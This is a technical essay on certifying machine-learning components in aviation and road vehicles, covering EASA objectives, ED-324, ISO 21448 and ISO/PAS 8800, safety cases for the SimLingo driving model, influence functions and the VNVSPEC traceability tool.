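Ordinary software and hardware in the same system still follow the usual V. The middle peak helps engineers locate faults. If the trained model fails at step 4, the cause is in the data, the design or the training. If it passes but the converted model fails at step 6, the conversion probably caused the fault. Conversion often rounds the weights to save memory, which can shift the model's outputs. SMIRK's detector reported a pedestrian only above a confidence of 0.448, so a shift of a few thousandths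 could remove a borderline detection.

EASA's concept papers, which guide early applicants but are not law, break the steps down into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, single out the following ones:

| Part of the W | Objective | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DM-07, DM-08 | Written requirements for data quality, such as completeness and correct labels, and a check that the data meet them |
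| Learning | LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance metrics, and results on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| Learning | LM-03 | A record of the training hardware and software, with formal qualification if the applicant relies on them as evidence |
| Learning | LM-04 | A quantified limit on the generalisation error |
| Return to the system | LM-06 | Evidence that the changes between the trained and the converted model did not degrade its behaviour |

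The objective on generalisation is much easier to meet by testing the finished model than by reasoning from its training data. In Pai's calculation, about 26,000 independent test images were enough for a tolerance of 0.012. A limit derived from the training images has to hold for every model that training could have selected. If there are $|H|$ such models, the simplest version of the formula becomes

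$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

A network with a million 8-bit weights can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln|H|$ is about 5.5 million. With Pai's tolerance and confidence, the team would need about 19 billion images. Sharper theorems reduce this number, but its size shows why a regulator cannot simply ask for a bound. EASA therefore managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to find concrete ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives, according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work.

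Objective LM-06 only requires comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. A detector that misses the same pedestrians at dusk before and after conversion would satisfy the objective. Evidence about the aircraft has to come from the requirements allocated at step 1 and the system tests after step 6.

### The machine learning constituent

The industry standard for this process is still a draft, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and ARP6983 by SAE International, its American counterpart. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019, and its chairs are Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales.

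The committee calls its unit the machine learning constituent. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines it as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The team treats this set as a single entity for assurance. The constituent can contain several separate pieces of software and hardware, or be one part of a larger piece of software. In both cases, it is where conventional system and safety engineering hands over to machine-learning development.

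The boundary of the constituent determines what kind of requirement systems engineers can allocate to it. In the braking aid for taxiing aircraft, a rule confirms a No Entry sign when the network finds it in six of 12 frames. If the rule is inside the constituent, the engineers can allocate a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, which remains valid when detection fails in several frames together. If the rule is outside, they must allocate a recall per frame, which depends on the false assumption that frames are independent. The slides include in the constituent the processing that the models need "for their execution", which might not cover the rule. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe models and input and output processing that together perform a specific function, which would cover it. The wider boundary is safer here because the requirement uses the same terms as the hazard analysis.

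The draft has separate processes within the constituent for requirements and architecture, data management, model design, validation, verification and implementation. The data process covers quality criteria, collection, preparation and splitting into training, validation and test sets. The draft therefore uses "validation" in both the system engineering sense and the machine learning sense.

Machine learning hands back to system engineering at implementation. Before software and hardware engineers apply their existing standards, the team must ensure that the model's performance will hold on the real architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that examining individual pieces of software or hardware cannot confirm this, so the team must assess it after integration. The system-level processes then stay largely unchanged. This limits the disruption to established practice, but it leaves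 the third link of the assurance argument, from model result to system behaviour, mostly to standards written without learned components in mind.

The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applied only up to DAL C, so if the hazard assessment, which comes first, assigned level A or B, the team had to find another route. It did not cover security or human factors.

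EASA has also started at level C and below. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it does not reduce the level merely because the learned part belongs to a larger system. That could affect the runway sign classifier, whose designers claimed level C for the system by combining two level D networks with a monitor. Aviation practice allows some division of levels between independent parts, and EASA might accept the argument if the team proved that the networks fail independently. The team has not yet done so.

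### Draft rules and a missing approval

Publication of ED-324 has slipped twice. When the committee's slides set a target of June 2026, about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot were still awaiting answers. In its April magazine, EUROCAE (2026) moved the target to the third quarter and said the aim was for regulators to recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance, a method that applicants can follow without negotiating their own. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due by 31 December. Reports with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

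On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its replies as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

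On 3 June 2026 EASA also issued a wider concept paper as a proposal. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3, in which the system may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's guidance now covers much more than ED-324, the standard that is supposed to show applicants how to comply. A team with a reinforcement-learning agent can read what EASA expects but will not find a process for meeting those expectations in ED-324.

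No AI traffic-detection system appears to have EASA's approval yet, although several forecast dates have passed. Daedalean sought approval at DAL C for a camera system that looks for other aircraft, and developed the aeroplane version, PilotEye, with the US manufacturer Avidyne. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected at the end of the year. That October, the US pilots' association AOPA said PilotEye was still undergoing certification. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* repeated this in June. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns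 of runway overruns to be certified first.

EASA's (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists the agency's recent AI work but mentions no approved product. Ryan's report on the agency's own AI conference that month mentions none either. Both could have left out an approval, since neither was meant to list certificates, but EASA would have had good reason to announce its first.

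In the United States, Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how one learned function, which recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, can comply with existing rules. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose a DAL D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle a new certification question in a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network still had to meet all the usual assurance requirements for its level.

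This is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but cruise altitude is an easier case than sign detection because engineers can check the network against the older algorithm. That algorithm can presumably compute the right answer for any input, much as the original table could for ACAS Xu, whereas no such algorithm exists for finding a sign in fog.

### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the earlier car safety standard, covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction, for instance because a sensor fails or a programmer makes a mistake. But a camera system can be free of faults and still miss a pedestrian. *ISO 21448* (2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO's public summary defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are either insufficiencies of specification, where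 engineers specified the behaviour wrongly or incompletely, or performance insufficiencies, where the system cannot perform the specified behaviour well enough.

Both kinds of insufficiency occurred in Tempe. The missing goal of crossing away from a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable labels were a performance insufficiency. ISO 21448 calls the circumstance in a scene that sets off the hazardous behaviour a "triggering condition". In Tempe, it was a person pushing a bicycle across the road. If Uber's engineers had looked for triggering conditions systematically, they would have found one immediately in their operators' regular encounters with jaywalkers.

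ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, narrowing the ODD or improving the component, and then test whether the change worked. They have to search for the unknown ones, for example by driving long distances or generating random scenes in simulation. Before testing, they set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derive validation targets from them. If the criterion is at most one harmful false braking in 10 million kilometres, cars would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a harmful false braking to support it with 95% confidence. The standard does not set the criterion, which may also rest on a qualitative comparison with existing systems. SMIRK's team could therefore follow the standard without having a tolerable collision rate from which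 to derive its 93% figure.

*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) extends the analysis into the learned component. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later withdraw or turn into a full standard. According to its public summary, it addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. Engineers derive AI safety requirements from the vehicle's requirements, choose a design that can limit failures, verify and validate the result, and build an assurance argument for the vehicle as a whole.

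For the hypothetical car at dusk, a suitable AI safety requirement would set the largest permitted chance that the component fails to confirm a pedestrian before the car is 21 metres away. It would also define the inputs this limit covers, such as the range of light, clothing and partial concealment. The allocation has to be open to revision because the team may discover during training that no available model can meet the requirement. The team would then have to return to the system engineers, who might lower the speed limit or add a radar.

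Engineers then apply the same discipline to the data through a dataset life cycle. They analyse how shortcomings in a dataset could lead to a hazard, write requirements for it, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it while the system is in use. They verify the dataset by checking it against its written requirements, and validate it by checking that a dataset of this kind serves the AI safety requirement.

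Two earlier projects show why a team needs both verification and validation. SMIRK's development data lacked children and road workers, so on their own they would have failed verification. The runway sign images could have passed verification on distance but would have failed validation, because the system had to recognise signs much farther away than the data requirements covered.

The resulting boundaries can be compared directly:

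| | ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 draft | ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that receives the requirements | Machine learning constituent | AI system, which may include non-AI processing around the model |
| Starting point | Hazard assessment and DAL | Vehicle hazards, including those without a fault, and acceptance criteria |
| Learning methods | Supervised, completed before service | No such limit in the published scope |
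| Highest severity | DAL C | No such ceiling in the published scope |
| Treatment of data | A data management process with quality criteria | A dataset life cycle with its own safety analysis |

Emergency braking is already in mass production, and a specification that excluded serious hazards would be of little use to the companies that make it. The lack of such a limit for cars is therefore not evidence that car engineers have solved the problems aviation engineers have postponed. The road documents give the team more freedom but require it to justify more of its own choices, so their value depends heavily on who examines that justification.

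### Whether a rigorous process can replace a measured rate

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about how much weight ED-324 gives to the development process instead of the finished artefact. Aviation assigns software a development assurance level (DAL) instead of a failure rate, and the dispute is over whether this practice can extend to a trained model.

The strongest reason for relying on process is how long a system would have to run without failure to show that it meets the limits. For a large airliner, the permitted frequency of a failure falls by a factor of 100 from DAL C to B, and again from B to A. The table shows how many failure-free hours are needed to demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence, and how long a fleet of 50 aircraft would take to accumulate them if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

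| Level | Permitted failures per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 200 years |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 20,000 years |

Someone would also have to detect the system's failures. A traffic detector that misses an aircraft leaves no record of the miss unless another sensor or a person notices the aircraft. A team that retrains the model has to justify counting the hours accumulated before retraining, or start again.

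Examining the development process also reveals faults that an average score hides, such as the gap in SMIRK's development data. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning that produced it. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade publication Military & Aerospace Electronics, similarly states that high accuracy is not enough for certification, because engineers must also know the conditions in which a model's performance declines.

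Confidence in rigorous software development comes from decades of service by code that people wrote line by line and others could review. Trained networks have no comparable record, which is the first argument for measurement. A reviewer can confirm that a team followed every step of the W-shaped process and still not know whether the weights encode an unwanted rule. The runway sign team could claim to meet 14 of 23 aviation objectives directly even though its distance requirements contradicted one another. Good records of the data do not establish that a particular model is good either, since the same data can yield many models.

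The FAA has described six characteristics from which it expects applicants to derive requirements and provide evidence about the deployed system:

- precision, meaning how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence, as a statistical measure
- sensitivity of the output to changes in the input
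- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

This list also has a gap. Bezzecchi and colleagues present unintended behaviour as what the model does with inputs outside its ODD. A network that treats any red panel at a normal airport as a No Entry sign would be acting inside its ODD, so the fault would count only as part of the expected error. It would barely affect that error if red panels were rare in the test data.

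The committee's slides contain elements of both positions. They describe a performance-based approach in which safety means meeting thresholds with an accepted level of error. They also treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These descriptions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold, in which case a correct detector may miss one sign in ten. Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Alex Scerri that his company verifies its model on separate data and then locks it, which makes it "a deterministic system". The locked model is deterministic, but its failure rate in service also depends on the images it receives, as in Pai's analysis.

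The quantitative argument for relying on process instead of measurement is much weaker at the levels that ED-324 covers than at those it excludes. Two years of silent recording by 50 aircraft is expensive, but manufacturers could do it, and the constituent's requirement at level D is easier still to test. At level C and below, a rigorous process therefore does not justify skipping measurement. The process is still essential to measurement, because only records can show that the test images were independent of the training images and reflected the intended airports and weather. At levels A and B, neither process nor measurement is an established way to assure a model that no formal proof can cover. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes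 uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

A manufacturer that buys a trained model can measure the model's errors, confidence and sensitivity without the supplier's help, but it cannot meet EASA's data objectives unless the supplier provides the training records.

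## When someone else trained the model: a driving system built on a vision-language model

SimLingo, a research system that drives a simulated car, is built on a general-purpose model that other organisations trained on pictures and text. A team at the British self-driving company Wayve adapted the model for driving (Renz, Chen and colleagues, *SimLingo*, 2025). *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues) then used SimLingo as the example for a safety case.

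SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single model that takes in images and text and produces text and driving actions. Its inputs are an image from a front-facing camera, the car's speed, directions and a written instruction. It first writes a short commentary on what the car should do and why. It then predicts the path ahead as points one metre apart, and the car's position every quarter of a second. Two conventional controllers turn these predictions into steering, acceleration and braking. The system has no separate pedestrian detector whose recall an engineer could measure.

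### Hazards from a passenger's instructions

A passenger who can talk to the car can ask it to do something dangerous, such as reverse while a pedestrian is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues build their method, RAISE, around this hazard. They list five functions of SimLingo and nine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They work out what happens if each function fails during each manoeuvre, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

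Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so a car that refused every instruction would do well in it. RAISE therefore adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction. Yu and colleagues want the car to accept these instructions so that it doesn't collect too many penalty points. This is a weak reason, because the points are part of the simulator's scoring and not a danger to anyone.

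The analysis leads to two GSN patterns. One argues that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts suitable ones, and both divide the claim by driving situation. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, in a context that includes the CARLA driving simulator, a camera as the sensor, and other road users who behave randomly. In the last step, the analyst searches the system's existing documents for evidence to support each of the lowest goals. The argument can then be no stronger than tests that somebody ran for another purpose. For SimLingo, the obvious document is the original paper, which offers the following:

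| Function in the hazard analysis | Published result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Processes camera information properly | No infractions on 67% of 220 short simulated routes | Error rates by type of object or condition |
| Reaches the destination | A smaller version without language covered 18% of the distance on CARLA's official long routes | Any official long-route test of the full system |
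| Comments on the driving | 78.9 on an automated score of agreement with reference comments | Evidence that the comments control the driving |
| Matches its actions to language | Followed 73% of test instructions | Tests in which the car carried out the instructions |
| Rejects dangerous instructions | None | The share of dangerous instructions rejected |

The score is 18% partly because the builders programmed the smaller version to stop early, since CARLA's scoring can penalise a car for driving farther. That makes sense in a competition, but the result is poor evidence that a car reaches its destination.

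The missing rejection rate matters most, because the safety case depends mainly on the model rejecting dangerous instructions. Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo with a switch in its written prompt. When the switch is on, the model should follow any instruction, even to drive into an object. When it is off, the model should refuse unsafe ones. The 73% measures how well the model follows instructions with the switch on, and the published examples include accelerating at a red light. The aim was to check, without endangering anyone, that words affect the predicted path. A high score therefore shows that the model can follow dangerous instructions, but gives no evidence that it refuses them when the switch is off. A safety case would also need to establish who can turn the switch on.

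The list of manoeuvres has a similar gap. It includes U-turns, but SimLingo could not make one when Renz and colleagues told it to, because its training had not covered the concept. The text of the safety case contains no claim about training data, and Yu and colleagues leave support for traceability to later work.

### Three bodies of data

The phrase "training data" hides a division of ownership in a system like this one.

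| Data | Who produced them | What the builder can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The makers of the base model and its parts | The name and version of the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | The builder, with simulator scripts | Each sample's town, scenario and labelling rule |
| Test data | The makers of a public benchmark | The scenario that each route tests |

Pretraining is the long, general training a model receives before anyone adapts it to a task. SimLingo's base model, InternVL2-1B, combines an image encoder of about 300 million weights with Qwen2-0.5B, a language model from Alibaba. The base model thus involves at least two suppliers, one of which built on the other's model. Renz and colleagues name the models and their sizes but not the data used to pretrain them.

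Those data affect how well the system drives. The smaller version of SimLingo scored 6.87 on CARLA's official test with a pretrained image encoder, and 0.45 when the same encoder started from scratch. In the full system, the team retrained all the encoder's weights but left the language model's original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, so much of the language supplier's work remains unchanged in the finished driver. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes another driving model that starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a later member of the same family. If base models like these reached the road, cars from competing manufacturers could share a defect that none of the manufacturers had introduced.

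Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to its task, is much easier to trace. The team recorded 3.1 million samples at four per second, or about 215 hours of simulated driving. The car was driven by a rule-based program that had direct access to the positions of everything in the simulation. The simulator tracks which scenario is active in each frame, so the builder gets the kind of tags that the runway sign team had to attach to its images, without extra work.

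The number of samples in the dataset would still not show what the model learned from. The team sorted interesting moments into "buckets", such as hard braking, red lights and pedestrian hazards, and drew from these at set rates. Each pass through the data used only 650,000 samples. No bucket is specifically for emergency vehicles, so an auditor would need both the dataset and the sampling rates to know how often the model saw an emergency vehicle. A third supplier also contributed to the training data, because the team used GPT-4 to reword the questions and answers about driving scenes.

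The test data come from Bench2Drive, a public benchmark with 44 kinds of scenario and five routes for each, according to *VECTOR-Drive*. Every route has a known scenario, so linking tests to requirements is easy. Showing that the test data are independent of the fine-tuning data is harder, because the test routes lie in CARLA's Towns 1 to 15 and the fine-tuning data come from Towns 1 to 10, 12 and 13. An auditor would have to compare individual routes for overlap.

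### Yielding to an emergency vehicle

A requirement might state that when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, the car must make room for it to pass safely. CARLA includes this scenario, and so does SimLingo's fine-tuning data. But SimLingo has only a forward view and no microphone, so it can't see the vehicle approaching or hear its siren, and no training data can make it meet the requirement.

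The pretraining data probably contain traffic rules and photographs of ambulances. Some of the rules conflict because drivers pull over to different sides in different countries. The builder can test whether the model recognises an ambulance in a picture, but cannot count the training examples or find out which rule was most common. A model that recognises an ambulance in a photograph may still fail to make room for one in traffic.

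In the fine-tuning data, the car moves aside for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, but the camera image shows only the road ahead. The expert program moved aside because the simulator gave it the vehicle's position, and a script added a comment such as "Give way to the emergency vehicle." A model trained on such samples can learn to ignore the lesson, or to move aside in response to a coincidence, such as a particular stretch of road. Yet the dataset would meet a data requirement to include emergency vehicles approaching from behind, and a coverage measure would count the condition as present. The requirement should also have specified that the car's own sensors must be able to detect the vehicle.

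The test data include the scenario, but Renz and colleagues don't publish a separate score for it. SimLingo scored 53% on a group of routes called "give way". The paper also lists ten other models and a smaller version of SimLingo, and their scores in this group are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten routes, or two scenarios of five routes each. If one of those scenarios is yielding to an emergency vehicle, a car that never yielded but always passed the other scenario would score 50%.

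The main score hides even more. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle multiplies the route's score by 0.7, the same penalty as for running a red light. Bench2Drive uses nearly the same formula. A car that failed on all five emergency routes but otherwise drove perfectly would lose only 0.7 points out of 100 overall. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.95 in SimLingo's average score of 85.1 across repeated training runs. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead divides the score by one plus 0.4 for each such failure, so a single failure on an otherwise perfect route still leaves about 71 points.

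Newer systems do better on this group. *DriveMind* (2026) reports 70% on giving way, although its system completed only 54% of all routes without an infraction, compared with 67% for SimLingo. A buyer who chose between the two by the overall figure would pick SimLingo, which gives way less often. Small gains in this group mean little, however. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rise from 40% to 50% for one of its models, which is one more route out of ten.

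The best evidence on what a system needs to meet the requirement comes from *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026). Its model, BevAD, has cameras all round the car, but learned to yield to an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind only after the researchers gave it more training data. The paper attributes the failures of earlier systems to a lack of either all-round cameras or data. It illustrates the result with example scenes and gives no failure rate for this scenario. Five successes in five independent tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than about 45% of the time. Specialised tests of interactions with emergency vehicles, such as the one in *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), could supply more encounters.

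### What can stand in for the missing trace

The supplier's documentation is the easiest substitute to obtain. A model card might list the main data sources, the date on which collection stopped and known weaknesses. A builder could learn from it that the images came mostly from one country, but not what the model learned from those images. The builder should at least record exactly which weights it received. This is straightforward for SimLingo, because the team had the weights and modified them. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change it outside the builder's control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies such updates as one reason a safety case can go out of date although its owner has changed nothing.

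Behavioural tests can be run without the supplier's help, but each one has to be tied to a requirement. For the emergency-vehicle requirement, that means reporting results for the five relevant routes separately, adding many more routes with different speeds and traffic, and including some on which the car should not pull over. SimLingo's comments cannot replace these tests. Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in driving when the model commented before acting, so a correct comment about an ambulance would not show that the comment caused the car to pull over.

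Builders can also enforce limits outside the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that the surrounding system imposes, such as blocking access to a tool, from limits that depend on the model's training, such as a learned refusal. SimLingo's refusal of dangerous instructions is learned, so testers would have to try to break it. A separate filter that blocked every request to speed up at a red light would be easier to inspect, and the argument for it would not depend on pretraining. However, external limits are better at preventing actions than at producing them. A monitor like the one in the runway sign classifier can suppress an output, but making room for an ambulance requires building a function that detects the ambulance and steers.

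### Estimating which examples shaped an answer

Training-data attribution is an attempt to recover part of the trace from the model itself by estimating how an output would have changed if a particular training example had carried more or less weight. The classic method, influence functions, comes from statistics.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. Suppose the engineer adds a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to that example and trains again. The new best weights differ slightly, and calculus gives the rate of change without any retraining. If $f(\theta)$ is the output of interest, such as how far the car moves aside, its rate of change is

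$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the example pushes the weights, and $\nabla f$ shows how the output responds to each weight. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, so it measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

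For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns to predict a stopping distance from four measurements of 10, 12, 14 and 24 metres, and its best guess is their average, 15. With the usual squared loss, $H$ equals 1, and the formula estimates that removing the 24 would change the prediction by (15 − 24)/4, or −2.25 metres. The average of the other three is 12, so the actual change is −3 metres. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size, and it would improve with more data.

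The exact formula is unusable for a large model. With a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries and would take up about 4 exabytes (4 billion gigabytes). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of $H$ on language models with up to 52 billion weights, and found it about as accurate as earlier estimators and orders of magnitude faster. The method also needs a gradient for every training example under consideration, so they tested ways to reduce this computation, such as first selecting passages that share words with the query.

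"Accurate" has a narrow meaning here. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* that influence estimates for neural networks often agree poorly with the effect of removing an example and retraining. They agree much better with the effect of nudging the finished model away from the example while keeping it close to its current behaviour. The estimates can help an engineer find mislabelled images, but they don't prove to an auditor that the car would have behaved differently without a certain example.

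SimLingo's builder could answer the auditor's question for its own data. One training run took 24 hours on eight graphics processors, so three runs without the emergency-vehicle samples would take 576 processor-hours. The team could compare their results with those of the three runs it already has. Researchers did much the same with the satellite images of aircraft, retraining a model without each combination of conditions in turn. The SimLingo comparison would need far more than five test routes to show a clear difference.

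The builder cannot retrain on the pretraining data or calculate the influence of its examples, because it does not have them. The supplier could run the calculation, but somebody would have to trust the supplier's answer. Attribution also ranks only examples that are in the training data. SimLingo fails to see an ambulance behind it because its input never included a rear image, and no ranking of the training data would identify that cause.

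### Arguments built from discoveries

Engineers conventionally specify what a function must do before building it, but developers of a general-purpose model train it first and then find out what it can do. Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies to work out how to argue for the safety of such systems. They organize claims, arguments and evidence in a structure similar to GSN's and offer four reusable patterns.

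The "discovery-driven" pattern starts with a limited claim that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. For the emergency vehicle, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The team argues by deduction that the external controls work, for instance that a speed limiter applies whatever the model requests.
2. Testers look for failures and discover that the car does not yield.
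3. The team compares explanations, such as too few examples or no rear view, by changing one factor at a time.
4. It makes the repair, then measures the failure rate again and shows with stated confidence that the rate is below a threshold.
5. It adds the new scenario to its regular tests and defines which events in service will reopen the argument.

Here the trace runs partly backwards, since a test reveals a failure, the failure leads to a requirement, and the requirement leads to new data. The links can be as complete as in a conventional project for every failure that testers find, but testers cannot tell from this process when they have searched enough. Lee and colleagues found that many published safety cases do not define what counts as acceptable or how good the evidence must be. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring in service.

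Their own case study shows how difficult the last steps are. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with GPT-4o, which received the scoring rules in its prompt and was not fine-tuned. The builder could therefore trace only the prompt, the rules and 200 synthetic test cases. No bid has a known correct score, so the team used the "marginal-risk" pattern, which compares a new system with the one it replaces. The inconsistency rate was 3.0% for pairs of humans and 2.8% for pairs of a human and the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and that, with 95% confidence, it stays under a limit of 5%.

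The figures support less than that. If the rates count inconsistent cases, the gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than one case in 200, and even five inconsistent cases would leave a 95% upper limit slightly above 5%. The top claim also covers safety and fairness, for which the case study gives no figures. Agreement is also a weak substitute for correctness, since a model that shared the reviewers' prejudices would agree with them more often. The team withheld historical bids from the model to avoid this kind of bias, but it could not control GPT-4o's pretraining data.

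### Whether system-level evidence can be enough

One view is that systems like these cannot support a conventional trace at all. Lee and colleagues point out that training on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, produces abilities that no requirement specified, and that behaviour depends on the prompt and the surrounding software. In SimLingo, a requirement about ambulances can be traced to a few scripted scenarios, but the trace ends at weights that other companies trained on unknown data. A regulator who takes this view would refuse to approve such a model for serious functions, or approve it only behind a conventional safety system.

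The opposing view is that what the finished system does can justify its use, whatever its origin. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from justifying a design to justifying behaviour, though they keep deductive arguments for controls. Durand and colleagues similarly argued that certification needs to trace only the finished model and its test set.

SimLingo's lack of a rear view gives some support to the second view. Without knowing anything about InternVL2's pretraining, a tester could discover that the car never yields, and the cause is a camera specification that the builder controls. Showing that a car fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 independent successes. A simulator can produce that many, but the argument then depends on how closely the simulator resembles real streets, and Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo only in simulation.

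System-level evidence is much weaker where nobody has thought to write a requirement. An engineer who can read the training data may notice an odd pattern and write a test for it, but one who has only the finished weights has to guess where to look. The evidence also applies to only one version of the system, so a builder who replaces the base model with a newer one has to repeat the tests, including those for failures the old model never showed.

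## One linked record for auditors, developers and safety engineers

Repeating tests after a change is practical only if a team knows which tests, data and claims depend on what changed. Software teams usually reconstruct these links by hand, if they keep them at all, according to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*. In this July 2026 proposal, Mansur Arief of King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals and three colleagues present VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that stores the links in a file a computer can check. A team should be able to see at any time which tests cover each requirement, which requirements have no test, and which clauses of a standard the results support.

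### From a requirement to a verdict

The worked example is a service that returns diagnoses from images.

1. A requirement enters the file. A user writes it, or the team imports it from one of five catalogues, which hold 116 requirements based on software documentation and published standards. Here the user's requirement is that the service must not return a diagnosis when image quality is outside the ODD.
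2. The requirement passes a quality gate. Eight rules flag defects such as vague words ("fast"), escape clauses ("as appropriate"), several conditions in one statement and missing pass criteria.
3. An engineer derives a measurable requirement from it. The service must reject images with a blur score above 0.35, and the criterion is that it rejects every image in a set of blurred ones.
4. A developer writes a test and labels it with the requirement's identifier. Each run produces an evidence record with a verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive), a time and a link to the output.
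5. VNVSPEC joins everything in a directed graph, a set of points connected by one-way links such as "derives from" and "verifies". It rejects links that form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself.
6. The results roll up through the graph. Under the default policy, a requirement with one inconclusive result and no failures is inconclusive.

VNVSPEC reads results from the tools that developers already use and does not run tests itself. These tools include programs that try to prove that a property holds for every input in a range. If such a program fails to find a proof, the verdict is inconclusive, because only an input that violates the property shows that it is false.

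The same graph produces a different document for each reader. If the braking car failed its dusk test, an auditor would see a gap in a compliance matrix, a spreadsheet that lists each clause of a standard with the requirements that address it. A developer would see the failed test in a report on the latest code change, and a safety engineer would see unsupported evidence in a GSN diagram. VNVSPEC also compares successive reports and treats evidence that has disappeared as a fault.

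### Tested on itself

The measurements come from VNVSPEC itself and from artificial files. The team wrote 36 requirements for the tool and checks them against its 449 tests at every code change. In the latest released assessment, every requirement had passing evidence. Validating the specification takes 0.54 seconds on a two-core machine, and linking adds about 0.8 milliseconds to each test. Processing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of requirements, and loading a file of 10,000 takes about 10 seconds.

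To test the quality gate, Arief and colleagues planted four kinds of defect in each of the tool's own 36 requirements. The gate found all the escape clauses and all the missing criteria, but only 17 of the 36 vague phrases and none of the 36 added second conditions. The 19 vague phrases it missed were in requirements that had already triggered the same rule before the test. Missing a second condition is more serious. If a requirement says that a car shall brake for pedestrians and shall not brake for shadows, a test of the first half could make the whole requirement look verified.

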